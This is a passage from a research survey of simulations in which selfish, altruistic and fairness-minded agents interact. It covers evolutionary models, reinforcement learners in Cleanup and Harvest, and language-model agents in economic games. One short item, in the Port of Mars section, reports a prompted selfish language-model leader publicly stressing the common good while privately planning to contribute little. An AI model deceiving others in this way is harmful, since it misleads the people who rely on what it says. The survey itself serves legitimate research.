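Memory made little difference to sharing, probably because agents lived for at most 100 rounds and moved around too much to meet the same partners often. Permanently marking thieves more than halved stealing but didn't make agents generous. Sharing rose when a single gift earned an agent a friendly reputation for life, but the result varied so much between runs that the average of 3.7% is unreliable. That rule also let an agent give once and then steal without losing its friendly reputation.

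The family experiments show that whole societies can die out despite selection. Spronck and Berendsen made children too weak to survive without their parents' help, expecting parents to evolve generosity. Instead, all 20 societies died out within 150 rounds. When they added an instinct to feed one's children, the societies survived, but agents no longer needed to evolve sharing rules. Finally, they removed the instinct, banned stealing and started with 900 agents, enough to fill the grid. Only 20 of 2,000 societies survived. In these, parents did share with their children, as Hamilton's rule predicts. The 15.5% in the table describes only the 1% of societies that happened to have enough sharing at the start, so it doesn't show what selection usually produces.

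### Drowning and begging in BridgeWorld

*Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons* (Stenseke, 2022) combines selection with learning. The agents live on an island and cross bridges to find food on four other islands. On each outward crossing, an agent has a 10% chance of falling into the water, where it will drown unless another agent rescues it. If a rescue fails, both die. Agents can beg for food when hungry and ask one another where food is growing, though the answer may be true or false.

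Each agent has a level of courage, generosity and honesty between −1 and 1. Experience changes these levels according to the agent's objective. A selfish agent, for example, becomes less inclined to attempt rescues because they endanger it. When an agent dies, its replacement usually gets the average of two randomly chosen agents' levels, but 5% of replacements get random levels. Stenseke ran each version ten times, with 100 agents for 1,000 cycles. The figures are scaled death rates, so lower is better.

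| Objective | Death rate | Death rate when agents also copy successful ones |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish–selfless mix | 1.84 | 1.80 |
| Praise from others | 2.22 | 2.29 |
| None (selection only) | 2.45 | – |
| Selfish | 3.04 | 4.08 |

Agents with the mixed objective had a death rate about 39% lower than that of selfish agents. Copying successful agents benefited the mixed type slightly but made selfish societies much deadlier, because the most successful egoists helped others least. Agents seeking praise did only slightly better than agents that learned nothing. Stenseke explains that praise encouraged reckless rescues and excessive giving.

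The rescue rule shows why a balance between egoism and altruism could work best (own analysis). A rescue saves one life if it succeeds and loses an extra life if it fails, so it helps the group on average only when success is more likely than failure. A selfish agent never attempts a rescue, while a pure altruist would try even when success is very unlikely. An agent with a courage of 0 attempts only rescues with better than even odds, as a utilitarian would.

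However, Stenseke did not let objectives compete. The "mix" was a single objective that combined selfish and selfless aims, and every agent in the society had it. Selection acted only on courage, generosity and honesty. When agents could not learn, selection made them more cowardly and stingy, with average courage of −0.45 and generosity of −0.28 in one run, because those who sacrificed most died before they could pass on their traits. Stenseke expects freeloaders to exploit selfless agents in a mixed population, so the objective with the lowest death rate might not survive among egoists.

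### Hunter-gatherers run by language models

In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) did make moral types compete. A language model, GPT-5-mini, controlled each agent in a prehistoric society where agents gathered plants, hunted in teams, shared food, robbed, fought and had children. Children always inherited their parents' moral type. There were four types:

- **Universal** agents care about everyone, whatever the others' type.
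- **Reciprocal** agents care about those who show similar concern for others.
- **Kin-focused** agents care about their family and treat everyone else as a means.
- **Selfish** agents care only about themselves, except that they have children. They do not look after them.

Each run started with only eight agents, two of each type. Zhou and colleagues ran the basic setting eight times and three variations four times each, for a total of 20 runs. In the basic setting, food was plentiful, agents could see one another's types, and they had two rounds of discussion before acting. A type survived if at least one member was alive at step 80, so more than one type could survive a run.

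| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, types visible | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food, types visible | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| One round of discussion, types visible | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Kin-focused agents did best in the basic setting. They benefited from the universal agents' help and spent their surplus on their children. When agents' types were hidden, universal agents survived in every run and selfish agents survived in none. Zhou and colleagues explain that reciprocal agents sometimes mistook cooperative agents for selfish ones and refused to work with them. Universal agents helped everyone, so they did not need to judge others' types, and other agents did not misjudge theirs.

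This explanation is plausible, but four runs are far too few to establish it. Even if hiding types made no difference, universal agents would improve at least this much on the basic setting about 14% of the time (own calculation). Zhou and colleagues also count limited discussion as a setting where judging others takes a lot of effort and universal agents lead, but reciprocal agents did better there in their own results. The success of kin-focused agents is better supported, since they also won most often in eight runs of the basic setting with each of two other language models.

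The selfish agents lost partly because of how they were defined. Newborns start with so little health that they usually need food from their parents, and selfish parents give them none. An egoist that expected its children to help it later would have a reason to feed them. The selfish agents also attacked one another when food was scarce, much as Sugarscape's egoists did.

### More cooperation can mean less welfare

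Many evolutionary studies measure success by how often agents cooperate. Han and colleagues show that this can be misleading, because agents give up some of their own payoff to make cooperation spread. They simulated 50 agents playing the donation game, a form of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with b = 2 and c = 1. Besides plain cooperators and defectors, some populations contained punishers, who cooperate and then give up 1 point to reduce a defector's payoff. Others contained rewarders, who give up 1 point to raise a cooperator's payoff.

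Punishment usually produced more cooperation than reward but a lower total payoff. If each point spent changes the other agent's payoff by 3, punishing a defector destroys 4 points (1 from the punisher and 3 from the defector), while rewarding a cooperator adds a net 2. Making punishment more powerful generally increased cooperation and reduced welfare. The comparison somewhat favors reward, since a reward that gives the recipient more than the giver spends raises the total payoff even if it leads nobody to cooperate.

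Han and colleagues found the same conflict when an outside institution funded the incentives. When the institution had to spend about 1.43 points to give a cooperator 1 point, welfare was highest with only about half the agents cooperating. Larger rewards would have led more agents to cooperate, but the institution also had to reward those who were already cooperating, losing 0.43 points for every point they received. When each point spent on punishment took 3 points from a defector, welfare peaked at about 80% cooperation.

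A follow-up, *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2025), defined welfare as the population's total payoff minus what the institution spends. It found that the spending per agent that maximised welfare differed greatly from the spending that secured cooperation at the lowest cost. If each point spent gives a cooperator exactly one point, the payment cancels out of the total and affects welfare only by changing how agents behave. If it gives more, the institution can raise measured welfare by paying cooperators more than they need to keep cooperating.

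## Reinforcement learners with selfish and altruistic rewards

Selection spreads the objectives of the agents that reproduce most, but a reinforcement learner keeps the objective its designer gave it and changes only its behaviour. Researchers can therefore train a society of prosocial agents even if selection would have eliminated them. When such a society does badly, the cause may be the objective itself or the agents' failure to learn how to achieve it.

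### How a weighted reward makes an agent more altruistic

A learning agent follows a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. At first its actions are close to random. After each batch of experience, the training algorithm makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected, and less likely if they led to less. In Cleanup, a selfish agent gets a point for eating an apple and nothing for cleaning the river, so it learns to head for the apples. If the designer adds the other agents' apples to its reward, cleaning also increases its reward, provided someone eats the apples that grow. Lowering s, the weight on the agent's own payoff, strengthens this effect. The training algorithm can stay the same, and researchers still measure group welfare from the original payoffs.

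### Work up to 2024

Peysakhovich and Lerer studied reinforcement learners in stag hunts in 2018. According to *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, they proved that adding a weighted share of the partner's reward to a learner's own makes learners more likely to reach the good equilibrium.

To see why, suppose two hunters get 4 points each if both hunt the stag. Hunting a hare always brings 3, and hunting the stag alone brings 0. An egoist should hunt the stag only if its partner does so more than 75% of the time. With s = 0.5, the threshold falls to 37.5%, and a pure altruist prefers the stag if there is any chance that its partner will hunt it too (own calculation). Two learners that start by choosing at random will therefore drift towards hares if they are selfish and towards the stag if they weigh both payoffs equally.

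Also in 2018, Hughes and colleagues gave learners an aversion to inequality. Mohamed and colleagues explain that a dislike of being ahead makes an agent share in work such as cleaning, while a dislike of being behind gives it a reason to punish agents that take too much.

In 2020, McKee and colleagues compared uniform and mixed populations of agents with different SVO angles. According to the summary in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024), groups made up only of altruists earned more in total but shared their earnings less equally. Agents trained in mixed populations learned particularly general and successful policies. Roesch and colleagues later used the selfishness level to set the rewards of groups of five learners. *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior*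 lists this work among methods for promoting cooperation.

By 2024, it was fairly clear that concern for others could help learners cooperate. More recent studies have looked more closely at which learners do the unrewarded work.

### More apples, shared badly

Mohamed and colleagues trained groups of five agents in Cleanup for 5 million steps and tested each type of learner on eight new seeds. Their "benevolent" learners added a weighted average of the others' running reward totals to their own reward, so they were prosocial rather than purely altruistic. Some learners saw the others' true rewards, and the rest estimated them from the others' actions.

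| Learner | Sees others' rewards | Group's total | Poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | No | 248 | 5.4 |
| Benevolent | Yes | 1,530 | 0.0 |
| Benevolent, estimates used to adjust training | No | 1,286 | 83.1 |
| Inequity-averse | Yes | 964 | 95.9 |
| Inequity-averse, with a forecast | No | 1,353 | 251.5 |

The benevolent agents that saw the true rewards produced about six times as much as the egoists, but their poorest member got nothing. The richest agent ate a third of the apples and did almost no cleaning, while the two poorest did 96% of it. The cleaners were still rewarded, because their reward rose whenever another agent ate. If we care about the worst-off, this is a failure of the objective, which doesn't take into account how the apples are shared.

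The inequity-averse agents in the last row gave up little to share fairly. Each took about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning. Their total was 12% lower than the most productive group's, and the totals varied so much between seeds that even this gap is uncertain.

Oddly, these agents did better than those that knew the true rewards. Mohamed and colleagues think this is because the true rewards make an agent that is cleaning look worse off than it really is. Agents stopped eating when the penalty for being ahead was strong, so the researchers had to use a weak one. The forecast avoids this problem.

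Hiding the rewards did not by itself make the agents fairer. When benevolent agents added their estimates directly to their rewards, the group's total was 1,512 and the poorest agent again got nothing. The split was more even when the estimates only affected how strongly training reinforced each action. When two of the five agents valued an apple at 2 points instead of 1, which the others could not know, the poorest agents in groups using estimates were still better off than those in groups that saw the true rewards, and the totals were similar.

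In Harvest, with seven agents, the results were less encouraging. Benevolent agents who saw the true rewards had a total of 657 points, against 211 for egoists, but their poorest member got 0.6 on average, against 27.9 among the egoists. Benevolent agents using estimates had a total of 416, and their poorest member got 8.5. Inequity-averse agents who saw the true rewards had a total of −1,935. Totals can be negative only because agents in this game can fire a beam that takes 50 points from its target and 1 from the shooter. Inequity-averse agents had a reason to shoot whoever was ahead because they disliked being behind.

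#### When equality is expensive

Sharing more evenly had little downside in Cleanup, but it can have a much larger one in other games. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* uses a game in which a green agent and a red agent collect coins. An agent gets 1 point for collecting any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Fifteen out of sixteen coins are green.

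Two utilitarians should each collect only coins of their own colour. With 160 coins, the green agent would then get 150 points and the red agent 10. If the agents collect every coin, equal payoffs would require the red agent to take 35 of the green ones. Each agent would then end with 45 points, and the total would fall from 160 to 90 (own calculation).

Agents trained on the group's average reward learned to collect their own colours, as they should. Their equality score was 0.53, close to the 0.56 that a perfect division by colour would give. The paper's method, which raised equality to 0.99, has each agent work out one change that would improve its own return and another that would improve the group's. If the two changes conflict, the agent pursues the one for whichever return is lower, after removing the part that would harm the other return.

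The same method worked in Cleanup with four agents. Equality was 0.78, compared with 0.44 for agents trained on the group's average, and the average return was about the same. These results come from only four seeds.

### Utilitarians that miss the highest total

Xu and colleagues trained seven agents in Cleanup to maximise either the sum of everyone's expected payoffs, the utilitarian objective, or the sum of their logarithms, the "fair" objective. The utilitarian group levelled off at about 40 apples per episode, while the fair group reached about 120. The utilitarian group therefore did worse even by its own objective, which may favour an unequal outcome but never a lower total.

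The utilitarian agents aimed for the highest total but collected fewer than the 120 apples that the fair group showed were possible. Only two of the seven learned to harvest, while the others cleaned or did nothing, and the Gini coefficient was close to 0.8. The low total is mainly due to a failure to learn, so it doesn't show that utilitarian aims lead to fewer apples.

#### Idle agents and the credit problem

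The likely cause is that credit is hard to trace. If seven agents share one reward, an agent that stands still while the others work gets as much as they do, so training may reinforce standing still.

Suppose each agent's harvest varies randomly, and independently of the others', by about 2 apples per episode. The total for seven agents then varies by about 5.3 apples. An agent would need about seven times as many trials to learn that an action adds one apple from the total as from its own harvest (own calculation).

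The fair objective reduces this noise because it divides each agent's contribution to the training signal by that agent's expected payoff. An extra apple for an agent with an expected payoff of 10 counts four times as much as one for an agent with an expected payoff of 40. Xu and colleagues argue that this weakens the signal from other agents' rewards and encourages agents to explore when the shares become unequal.

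Other utilitarian learners have done much better. In the four-agent version of Cleanup, agents trained on the group's average reward earned about as much total reward as those trained with the fairer method. Xu and colleagues also trained their agents for only 300,000 steps, while Mohamed and colleagues used 5 million. More training or a better algorithm might have closed the gap.

#### The same objective with different results

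Mohamed and colleagues show learning failure even more clearly, because they could keep an agent's concern for others the same while changing how it learned. In their game Escape Room, each of five agents chooses to stay put, pull a lever or stand at a door. An agent loses 1 point for pulling the lever. If at least three agents pull it together, the door opens and each agent standing at the door gets 10 points. The best possible total is therefore 2 × 10 − 3 = 17, with three agents at the lever and two at the door.

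Selfish agents never learned to pull the lever. Benevolent agents who saw the true rewards scored 17, and those who used estimates of them to adjust training averaged 15.7. Benevolent agents who added the estimates to their own rewards scored 0. They had never got through the door, so they had no experience of the reward that others would get there and could not learn to value it.

In a control experiment in Harvest, Mohamed and colleagues rescaled each egoistic agent's own reward without adding any concern for others. The total reward rose from 211 to 302, and the poorest agent got 31.2 points, more than in any group with social preferences. Some of the improvement that researchers attribute to altruism could therefore come from changes in the size of the training signal.

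Cooperation can also depend on how much agents see. When each agent saw only the 15-by-15 area around it, the inequity-averse agents with a forecast stopped cooperating. Their estimates of others' rewards were as accurate as before, but the forecasts were now misleading, and removing the forecasts partly restored cooperation. The benevolent agents that used estimates to adjust training continued to cooperate.

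### Altruism combined with fairness

A designer can put both altruism and fairness in the reward, as *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* does. The paper appeared in July 2026 but uses the format of a 2022 conference, so the experiments may be several years old.

The paper's main experiment placed two agents in a version of Cleanup where the cleaning beam failed half the time. The combined learners had s = 0.3 and a moderate preference for equality. The paper compared them with egoists, utilitarians and inequity-averse agents over ten seeds. It also adjusted the equality score to be 0 instead of 0.5 when one of two agents takes everything.

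| Learner | Group's payoff per step | Equality of payoffs | Equality of cleaning | Runs in which both cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 9 of 10 |
| Utilitarian | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0 of 10 |
| Inequity-averse | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 2 of 10 |
| Egoist | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0 of 10 |

In every utilitarian run, one agent cleaned and the other ate nearly all the apples. The pair did almost as much cleaning as the combined learners but got much less from it. With two agents and an unreliable beam, cleaning seems to be more efficient when both do it. Sharing the work would have raised the utilitarians' total by about 70%, so their low score is another failure to learn.

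Changing one setting at a time isolated the effect of each preference. The pair cleaned more as s fell from 0.9 to 0.1, but at very low values of s, payoffs and work became much less equal, probably because a strongly altruistic agent will do all the cleaning itself. A stronger preference for fairness spread the work and the apples more evenly without significantly changing how much the pair cleaned.

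In Harvest, the combined learners scored 0.72 points per step, compared with 0.58 for utilitarians, 0.49 for egoists and 0.43 for inequity-averse agents. Every pair shared its apples fairly equally. Altruism was more useful than fairness here, since two agents can share the apples equally and still use them all up. The comparison used only one seed, so it is weak evidence for this ranking.

### Caring only about one's neighbours

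Agents that care about only some of the other agents can become easy to exploit. *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* connected 5, 7, 9 or 20 agents in various networks. In the simplest version, each agent added its neighbours' full payoffs to its own, so it acted as a utilitarian towards them and ignored everyone else. Unconnected egoists in groups of five averaged 48.3 points each in Harvest and 3.0 in Cleanup.

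In one five-agent star network, a hub was connected to four outer agents, who were connected only to the hub. In Cleanup, the hub became a full-time cleaner on all five seeds and earned the least. Its objective explains why. If the hub's cleaning produces four apples and each outer agent eats one, the hub's reward rises by 4. If an outer agent did the same cleaning and every other agent ate one apple, its reward would rise by only 1, because the hub is the only other agent whose apples count toward it (own example). The hubs of the seven- and nine-agent networks also spent nearly all their effort cleaning.

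The paper also tested a rule under which agents care only about neighbours with whom they form a triangle of mutual connections. In one network of five agents, three formed such a triangle and the other two belonged to none, which made them egoists. In Cleanup, some members of the triangle specialised in cleaning and at least one harvested for the group. The egoists ate apples without cleaning and ended up better off than the triangle members they exploited.

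By contrast, when the other agents cared about whichever agent best connected the network, that agent hardly ever cleaned. The others cleaned so that it could harvest.

In Harvest, agents can protect the apples by firing at those who take too many. The best-connected agents often fired the most and gathered the least, and the paper interprets this as costly punishment on their neighbours' behalf. In the star network, the hub learned to do this on only two of the five seeds. On the other three, the outer agents fired at one another indiscriminately, and the group's total was lower than in any other network. The hub had the same objective each time, so the difference came from learning.

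### The best weight varies

Several recent studies tried a range of weights. The table converts the best ones to the selfishness factor used here.

| Study | Game | Agents | Best s (own conversion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* | Cleanup and Harvest | 2 | 0.3 |
| Xu and colleagues, more stable algorithm | Cleanup | 7 | 0.59 |
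| Xu and colleagues, noisier algorithm | Cleanup | 7 | 0.67 |
| *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* | Harvest | 4 | 0.67 to 0.73 |

These figures are not strictly comparable. The first study combines the weight with a preference for equality, Xu and colleagues apply it to logarithms of payoffs, and the last study uses it only when the agent's interests and the group's don't conflict. Even so, the figures give little support for one value of s being best everywhere, and the best weight differed even between two algorithms in the same game.

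Giving everyone equal weight produced the fewest total apples and the least equality with Xu and colleagues' more stable algorithm. Agents with s = 0.59 did best, and those with s = 0.83 were too selfish to keep the river clean. When it is hard to tell which agent's actions led to a reward, some extra self-interest may help because an agent's own reward more clearly reflects what it did. The best weight for training may therefore be more selfish than the designer's values.

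None of these comparisons included pure altruists. The lowest value of s in the first study was 0.1, and the scales in the other two stop at utilitarianism, so we can't tell from these studies whether learners with s = 0 would fail as badly as the altruists in Sugarscape.

### Selfish learners and moral partners

Cleanup and Harvest are so complicated that it can be hard to work out what a perfect learner would do. This is easier in games with only two moves. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi studied pairs of moral learners in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), and populations of them in 2024.

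In the 2024 study, Tennant and colleagues use a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points and mutual defection gives each 1. A lone defector gets 4 and its partner gets 0. This is the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, with 1 point added to every payoff. A selfish learner receives its own payoff as its reward, and the moral learners have other rewards. The last two columns show which move gives the highest immediate reward (own calculation).

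| Learner | Reward | If the partner cooperates | If the partner defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Own payoff | Defect | Defect |
| Utilitarian | Sum of both payoffs | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Duty-based | Penalty for defecting against a partner that cooperated last time | Cooperate | Either |
| Virtue: equality | Higher when payoffs are more equal | Cooperate | Defect |
| Virtue: kindness | Bonus for cooperating | Cooperate | Cooperate |

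For the duty-based learner, these columns refer to the partner's previous move. Other types are antisocial, including ones that seek a low total payoff, defect against cooperators or prefer unequal payoffs. None of the types is a pure altruist, but a pure altruist would behave just like the utilitarian here, because cooperating always raises the partner's payoff by more than it lowers the learner's own.

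#### A selfish learner that exploits its partner

Suppose a selfish learner plays a utilitarian one, and both start by choosing at random (own analysis). The selfish learner averages 2.5 points when it defects and 1.5 when it cooperates, so it learns to defect. The utilitarian learner's reward is the pair's total points. That total averages 5 when the utilitarian learner cooperates and 3 when it defects, so it learns to cooperate.

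The two agents settle into a pattern where the selfish learner gets 4 points in every round and the utilitarian gets 0. The utilitarian does not retaliate, because it is rewarded for the total and retaliating would reduce that from 4 to 2. Both agents have learned their objectives perfectly. More training would not protect the utilitarian, because its objective gives it no reason to protect itself.

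#### A selfish learner that cooperates

Now suppose the partner is duty-based (own analysis). It learns to cooperate whenever the selfish learner cooperated in the previous round, because defecting would bring a penalty. If the selfish learner defected, the duty-based learner gets the same reward whatever it does, and we assume it cooperates half the time.

| Selfish learner's behaviour | Its average payoff per round |
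|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3 |
| Alternates between the two moves | 2.75 |
| Always defects | 2.5 |

A selfish learner that tries all three patterns will find that it does best by cooperating, if it gives enough weight to later rounds (γ above about 0.67). The duty-based learner protects itself without considering its payoff, because it has no duty to those who have just defected. But this protection fails if the duty-based learner happens to cooperate with defectors more than two-thirds of the time, because the selfish learner then does better by defecting.

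The selfish learner also has to be able to discover the benefit of cooperation. Tennant and colleagues' agents use Q-learning, which values a move by its immediate reward plus the best value expected from the next situation. In the population study, an agent choosing its move sees only its partner's last one. In a fixed pair, this would keep the learner from discovering the benefit. Its move affects what its partner does in the following round, but it next sees the partner's current move, which it could not have influenced. Defecting would always look 1 point better, so the learner would keep getting 2.5 points when it could get 3. If it could also see its own last move, it could learn how that move affects its partner's next one (own analysis).

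#### Learners that choose their partners

Tennant and colleagues simulated populations of 16 agents for 30,000 episodes. In each episode, every agent saw the others' last moves, chose a partner and played one round with it. Each agent had one neural network for choosing partners and another for playing the game.

When agents can choose their partners, a selfish agent has an incentive to look cooperative so that others will choose it, and a conflicting incentive to pick cooperative partners and exploit them. Tennant and colleagues found that certain types of moral agent could steer selfish ones towards cooperation. Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi had found in 2020 that partner choice could lead to cooperation even when every agent was selfish.

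*The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) explains mathematically how this can happen. It proves that two partner-selection rules favour cooperation among learners if the agents differ enough in how often they cooperate. This condition makes sense because an agent gains nothing by leaving a defector if all the alternatives are just as likely to defect. When the model includes the randomness of actions and encounters, cooperation still rises at first if the agents learn slowly enough. In the long run, however, the agents tend towards either always cooperating or always defecting, so partner choice makes cooperation more likely but does not guarantee it.

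## Language-model agents told to be selfish or altruistic

A language-model agent usually receives its objective as a sentence and has to work out what that sentence requires in each situation, whereas a reinforcement learner receives its objective as a number after every action. Because the language-model agent's program doesn't calculate a weighted sum of payoffs, the agent's choices may not fit any single value of s.

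A model may interpret "altruistic" differently from the designer, since the word could mean giving everything away, sharing equally or helping those who help in return. Even if the interpretations match, the developer's earlier training may keep the model from fully following the instruction. Other sentences in the prompt can also conflict with the objective.

Designers can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further so that its weights change. An instruction affects a model only while it is in the prompt, and a designer can replace it in seconds. The effects of fine-tuning persist without an instruction, but fine-tuning teaches whatever behaviour earned reward in training, which may be narrower than the objective the designer intended.

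### Role prompts in economic games

Phelps and Russell (2023), in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, assigned characters to three 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The altruistic characters included a selfless philanthropist and a compassionate social worker, and the selfish ones included a cunning strategist and a shrewd businessperson. Other characters were cooperative or competitive, and a control group received neutral prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant." Phelps and Russell varied details of the prompts, such as capitalization and the order of the options, so that the results would not depend on one version.

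The agents played a six-round Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of $7, $5, $3 and $0. Their partners were programs that always cooperated, always defected or played Tit for Tat. The agents also played the Dictator Game, in which the agent alone decided how much money to give its partner.

| Character | Cooperative moves in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Share of money given in the Dictator Game |
|---|---|---|
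| Altruistic | 67% | 44% |
| Cooperative | 62% | 38% |
| Control | 56% | 18% |
| Selfish | 41% | 5% |
| Competitive | 34% | 3% |

The characters' generosity followed the expected order, but most altruistic agents gave exactly half of their money in the Dictator Game. Each dollar given away in this game costs the giver one dollar and brings the partner one, so an agent with s below 0.5 should give everything and one with s above 0.5 should give nothing. A weighted objective allows an even split only at s = 0.5, where the agent is indifferent to how the money is divided. It seems more likely that the model interpreted "altruistic" as "fair".

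The rest of the prompt may have contributed. It told every agent, including the altruists, that the object of the Dictator Game was to earn money for itself. The altruists therefore had two conflicting objectives, and giving half may have been a compromise.

A pure altruist should cooperate even with a defector, since this raises the partner's payoff from $3 to $7. Altruistic agents using the two earlier versions of the model cooperated much less when their partners defected, but those using the November 2023 version cooperated at least 75% of the time with every kind of partner.

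A far-sighted egoist should cooperate with Tit for Tat until the last round but exploit a partner that always cooperates. Only the June 2023 version's selfish agents cooperated significantly more with a Tit for Tat partner that opened with cooperation than with an unconditional cooperator. The other two versions became less cooperative when told to be selfish but showed no sign of making this distinction.

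Later models can follow a clear objective much more closely. Huang and colleagues told their prosocial agents to maximise the group's total, and in simple games the agents almost always did. This instruction also left much less to interpret than telling an agent to play a character such as a philanthropist.

Training may also have given recent models different default behavior. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* reports that recent models consistently defect in single-round dilemmas when nothing encourages them to cooperate. The GPT-3.5 control group cooperated on more than half its moves, but it played repeated games, where cooperating can benefit a player. The tendency an altruistic prompt must overcome may therefore depend on the model and the game.

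### Social value orientation in Port of Mars

A designer can try to avoid vague words by giving the model a number. Slumbers and colleagues did this in Port of Mars, a game in which five settlers share a base on Mars. In each round, players divide their time between maintaining the base and collecting resources for their own projects, which earn points. "Dirty" cards earn points but damage the base. If the base collapses, everyone's score falls to zero.

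Gemini 1.5 Flash controlled all five players. The prompts explained the SVO scale and assigned the players angles of −15°, 0°, 15°, 30° and 60°. The highest angle falls in the "altruistic" band, but the scale used the average of the other players' rewards, so in a group of five, a player at 60° values one of its own points about 2.3 times as much as a point for any other player. A utilitarian, who values everyone's points equally, would be at about 76° (own calculation), so all five players valued their own points more than any other player's.

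The angles still changed behaviour a lot. The −15° player spent about 3 blocks of time per round on maintenance and scored 10 points on average, while the 60° player spent about 7 and scored 4. The −15° player played a dirty card 60% of the times it could, and the 60° player 20%. Dirty-card use showed no steady trend among the players in between, so the model may have interpreted the ends of the scale better than the middle.

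Slumbers and colleagues also classified the trades that players proposed. In a fair trade, the proposer offered as much as it requested; in a generous one, it offered more, and in a selfish one, less. Players with low angles proposed selfish trades far more often than players with high angles, and they also rejected more trades. These labels leave out context, since a player might sensibly offer more than it requests when it urgently needs something.

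The base survived in 81% of games, a much higher rate than in recent experiments with people. Slumbers and colleagues suggest that the model may have cooperative tendencies that the prompts could not fully override. Another possible explanation is that the model's players met every round to plan. Without these meetings, the survival rate fell to 71%, so communication explains part of the success.

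The selfish players' maintenance work is weak evidence of a habit of cooperating, because they needed the base to survive in order to score. Sacrifices in a round they knew was the last would be better evidence, since an egoist would then have nothing left to protect. But the players didn't know when the game would end, so their choices in the final round can't show whether they had such a habit.

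The game also shows why an agent's statements are a poor guide to its objective. When the −15° player led, it told the others that the base's health came first, then privately planned to contribute very little. Bases survived more often under selfish leaders than under prosocial ones. Slumbers and colleagues think selfish leaders persuaded others to do more, whereas prosocial leaders were already contributing nearly as much as they could.

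### Strategies for hundreds of agents

Asking a model for every move takes a lot of computation when hundreds of agents are playing. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead asked each model to write a complete strategy in ordinary language and then turn it into a program. The programs could respond to other players during a game, but the models made no further decisions.

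Each prompt asked for a strategy that was either "collective" or "selfish" in attitude. To avoid depending on a single word, the team used four adjectives for each attitude. The collective ones were "altruistic", "benevolent", "collective" and "prosocial", so this group mixes altruism with utilitarianism. The models wrote 9,216 strategies for three games:

- **Public goods:** the game doubles all contributions and shares them equally.
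- **Collective risk:** a contribution costs 1 point, and everyone receives 2 points if at least half the group contributes.
- **Shared resource:** players harvest a stock that regrows, but heavy harvesting can destroy it.

The players were anonymous and could see only how many others had cooperated in the previous round. The table shows how often the strategies cooperated when the team tested them against every possible history in a short four-player game. In each cell, the first figure is for collective strategies and the second is for selfish ones.

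| Model | Public goods | Collective risk | Shared resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% / 8% | 79% / 19% | 51% / 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 39% / 14% | 70% / 22% | 33% / 12% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 67% / 9% | 91% / 24% | 67% / 15% |

All three models distinguished the two attitudes, but the same instruction produced quite different behaviour across models. In the public goods game, Gemini's collective strategies cooperated little more than half as often as Claude's. The choice of adjective also mattered. In that game, "altruistic" strategies differed most from the selfish ones and "collective" strategies differed least. In the shared resource game, all three models' strategies for the word "collective" were closer to the selfish strategies than to those for the other three collective words.

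Even the altruistic strategies were not purely altruistic. In the public goods game, Claude's most typical collective strategy, which it wrote when prompted with the word "altruistic", always contributes if at least half the other players did so in the previous round. If hardly any did, it contributes only a quarter of the time. A pure altruist would always contribute, because this raises everyone else's payoff. The strategy may be more cautious because the prompt also included an instruction to make it robust to many kinds of opponent.

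In the collective-risk game, players with collective strategies cooperated too much. Once half the group has contributed, another contribution loses the contributor a point and helps nobody, so groups did best when only about half their members had collective strategies. A player that couldn't communicate might still reasonably contribute in case too few others did.

#### Which strategies spread

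Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who each chose a model and an attitude for their AI assistant. Users tended to copy others whose assistants had earned more. After 2,000 generations, the results depended heavily on the size of the groups the assistants played in. Welfare in the table is the total payoff, scaled from the lowest possible (0%) to the highest (100%).

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
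|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Small groups sometimes consist entirely of collective agents by chance, and these groups can do well enough for others to copy them. A group of 64 is much less likely to have only collective agents. Cooperating in the public goods game also means giving up more in a large group, because a contributor gets back half of its contribution in a group of 4 but only about 3% in a group of 64 (own calculation).

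The most successful model also varied with the game and group size. In groups of 64, GPT's selfish strategies spread to 65% of users in the public goods game and 80% in the collective-risk game. In the shared resource game, Claude's selfish strategies were the most common, at 38%. In groups of 4 sharing a resource, 84% of users ended up with Gemini, split almost equally between its selfish and altruistic strategies. Welfare stayed high because Gemini's selfish strategies managed the resource well in small groups.

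These results show what users would copy if they cared only about payoffs. Real users might stay with a familiar assistant or prefer one that behaves well. The exact shares depended on how strongly users responded to differences in payoff, but large groups did worse at every strength tested.

### Formal rules in a market of egoists

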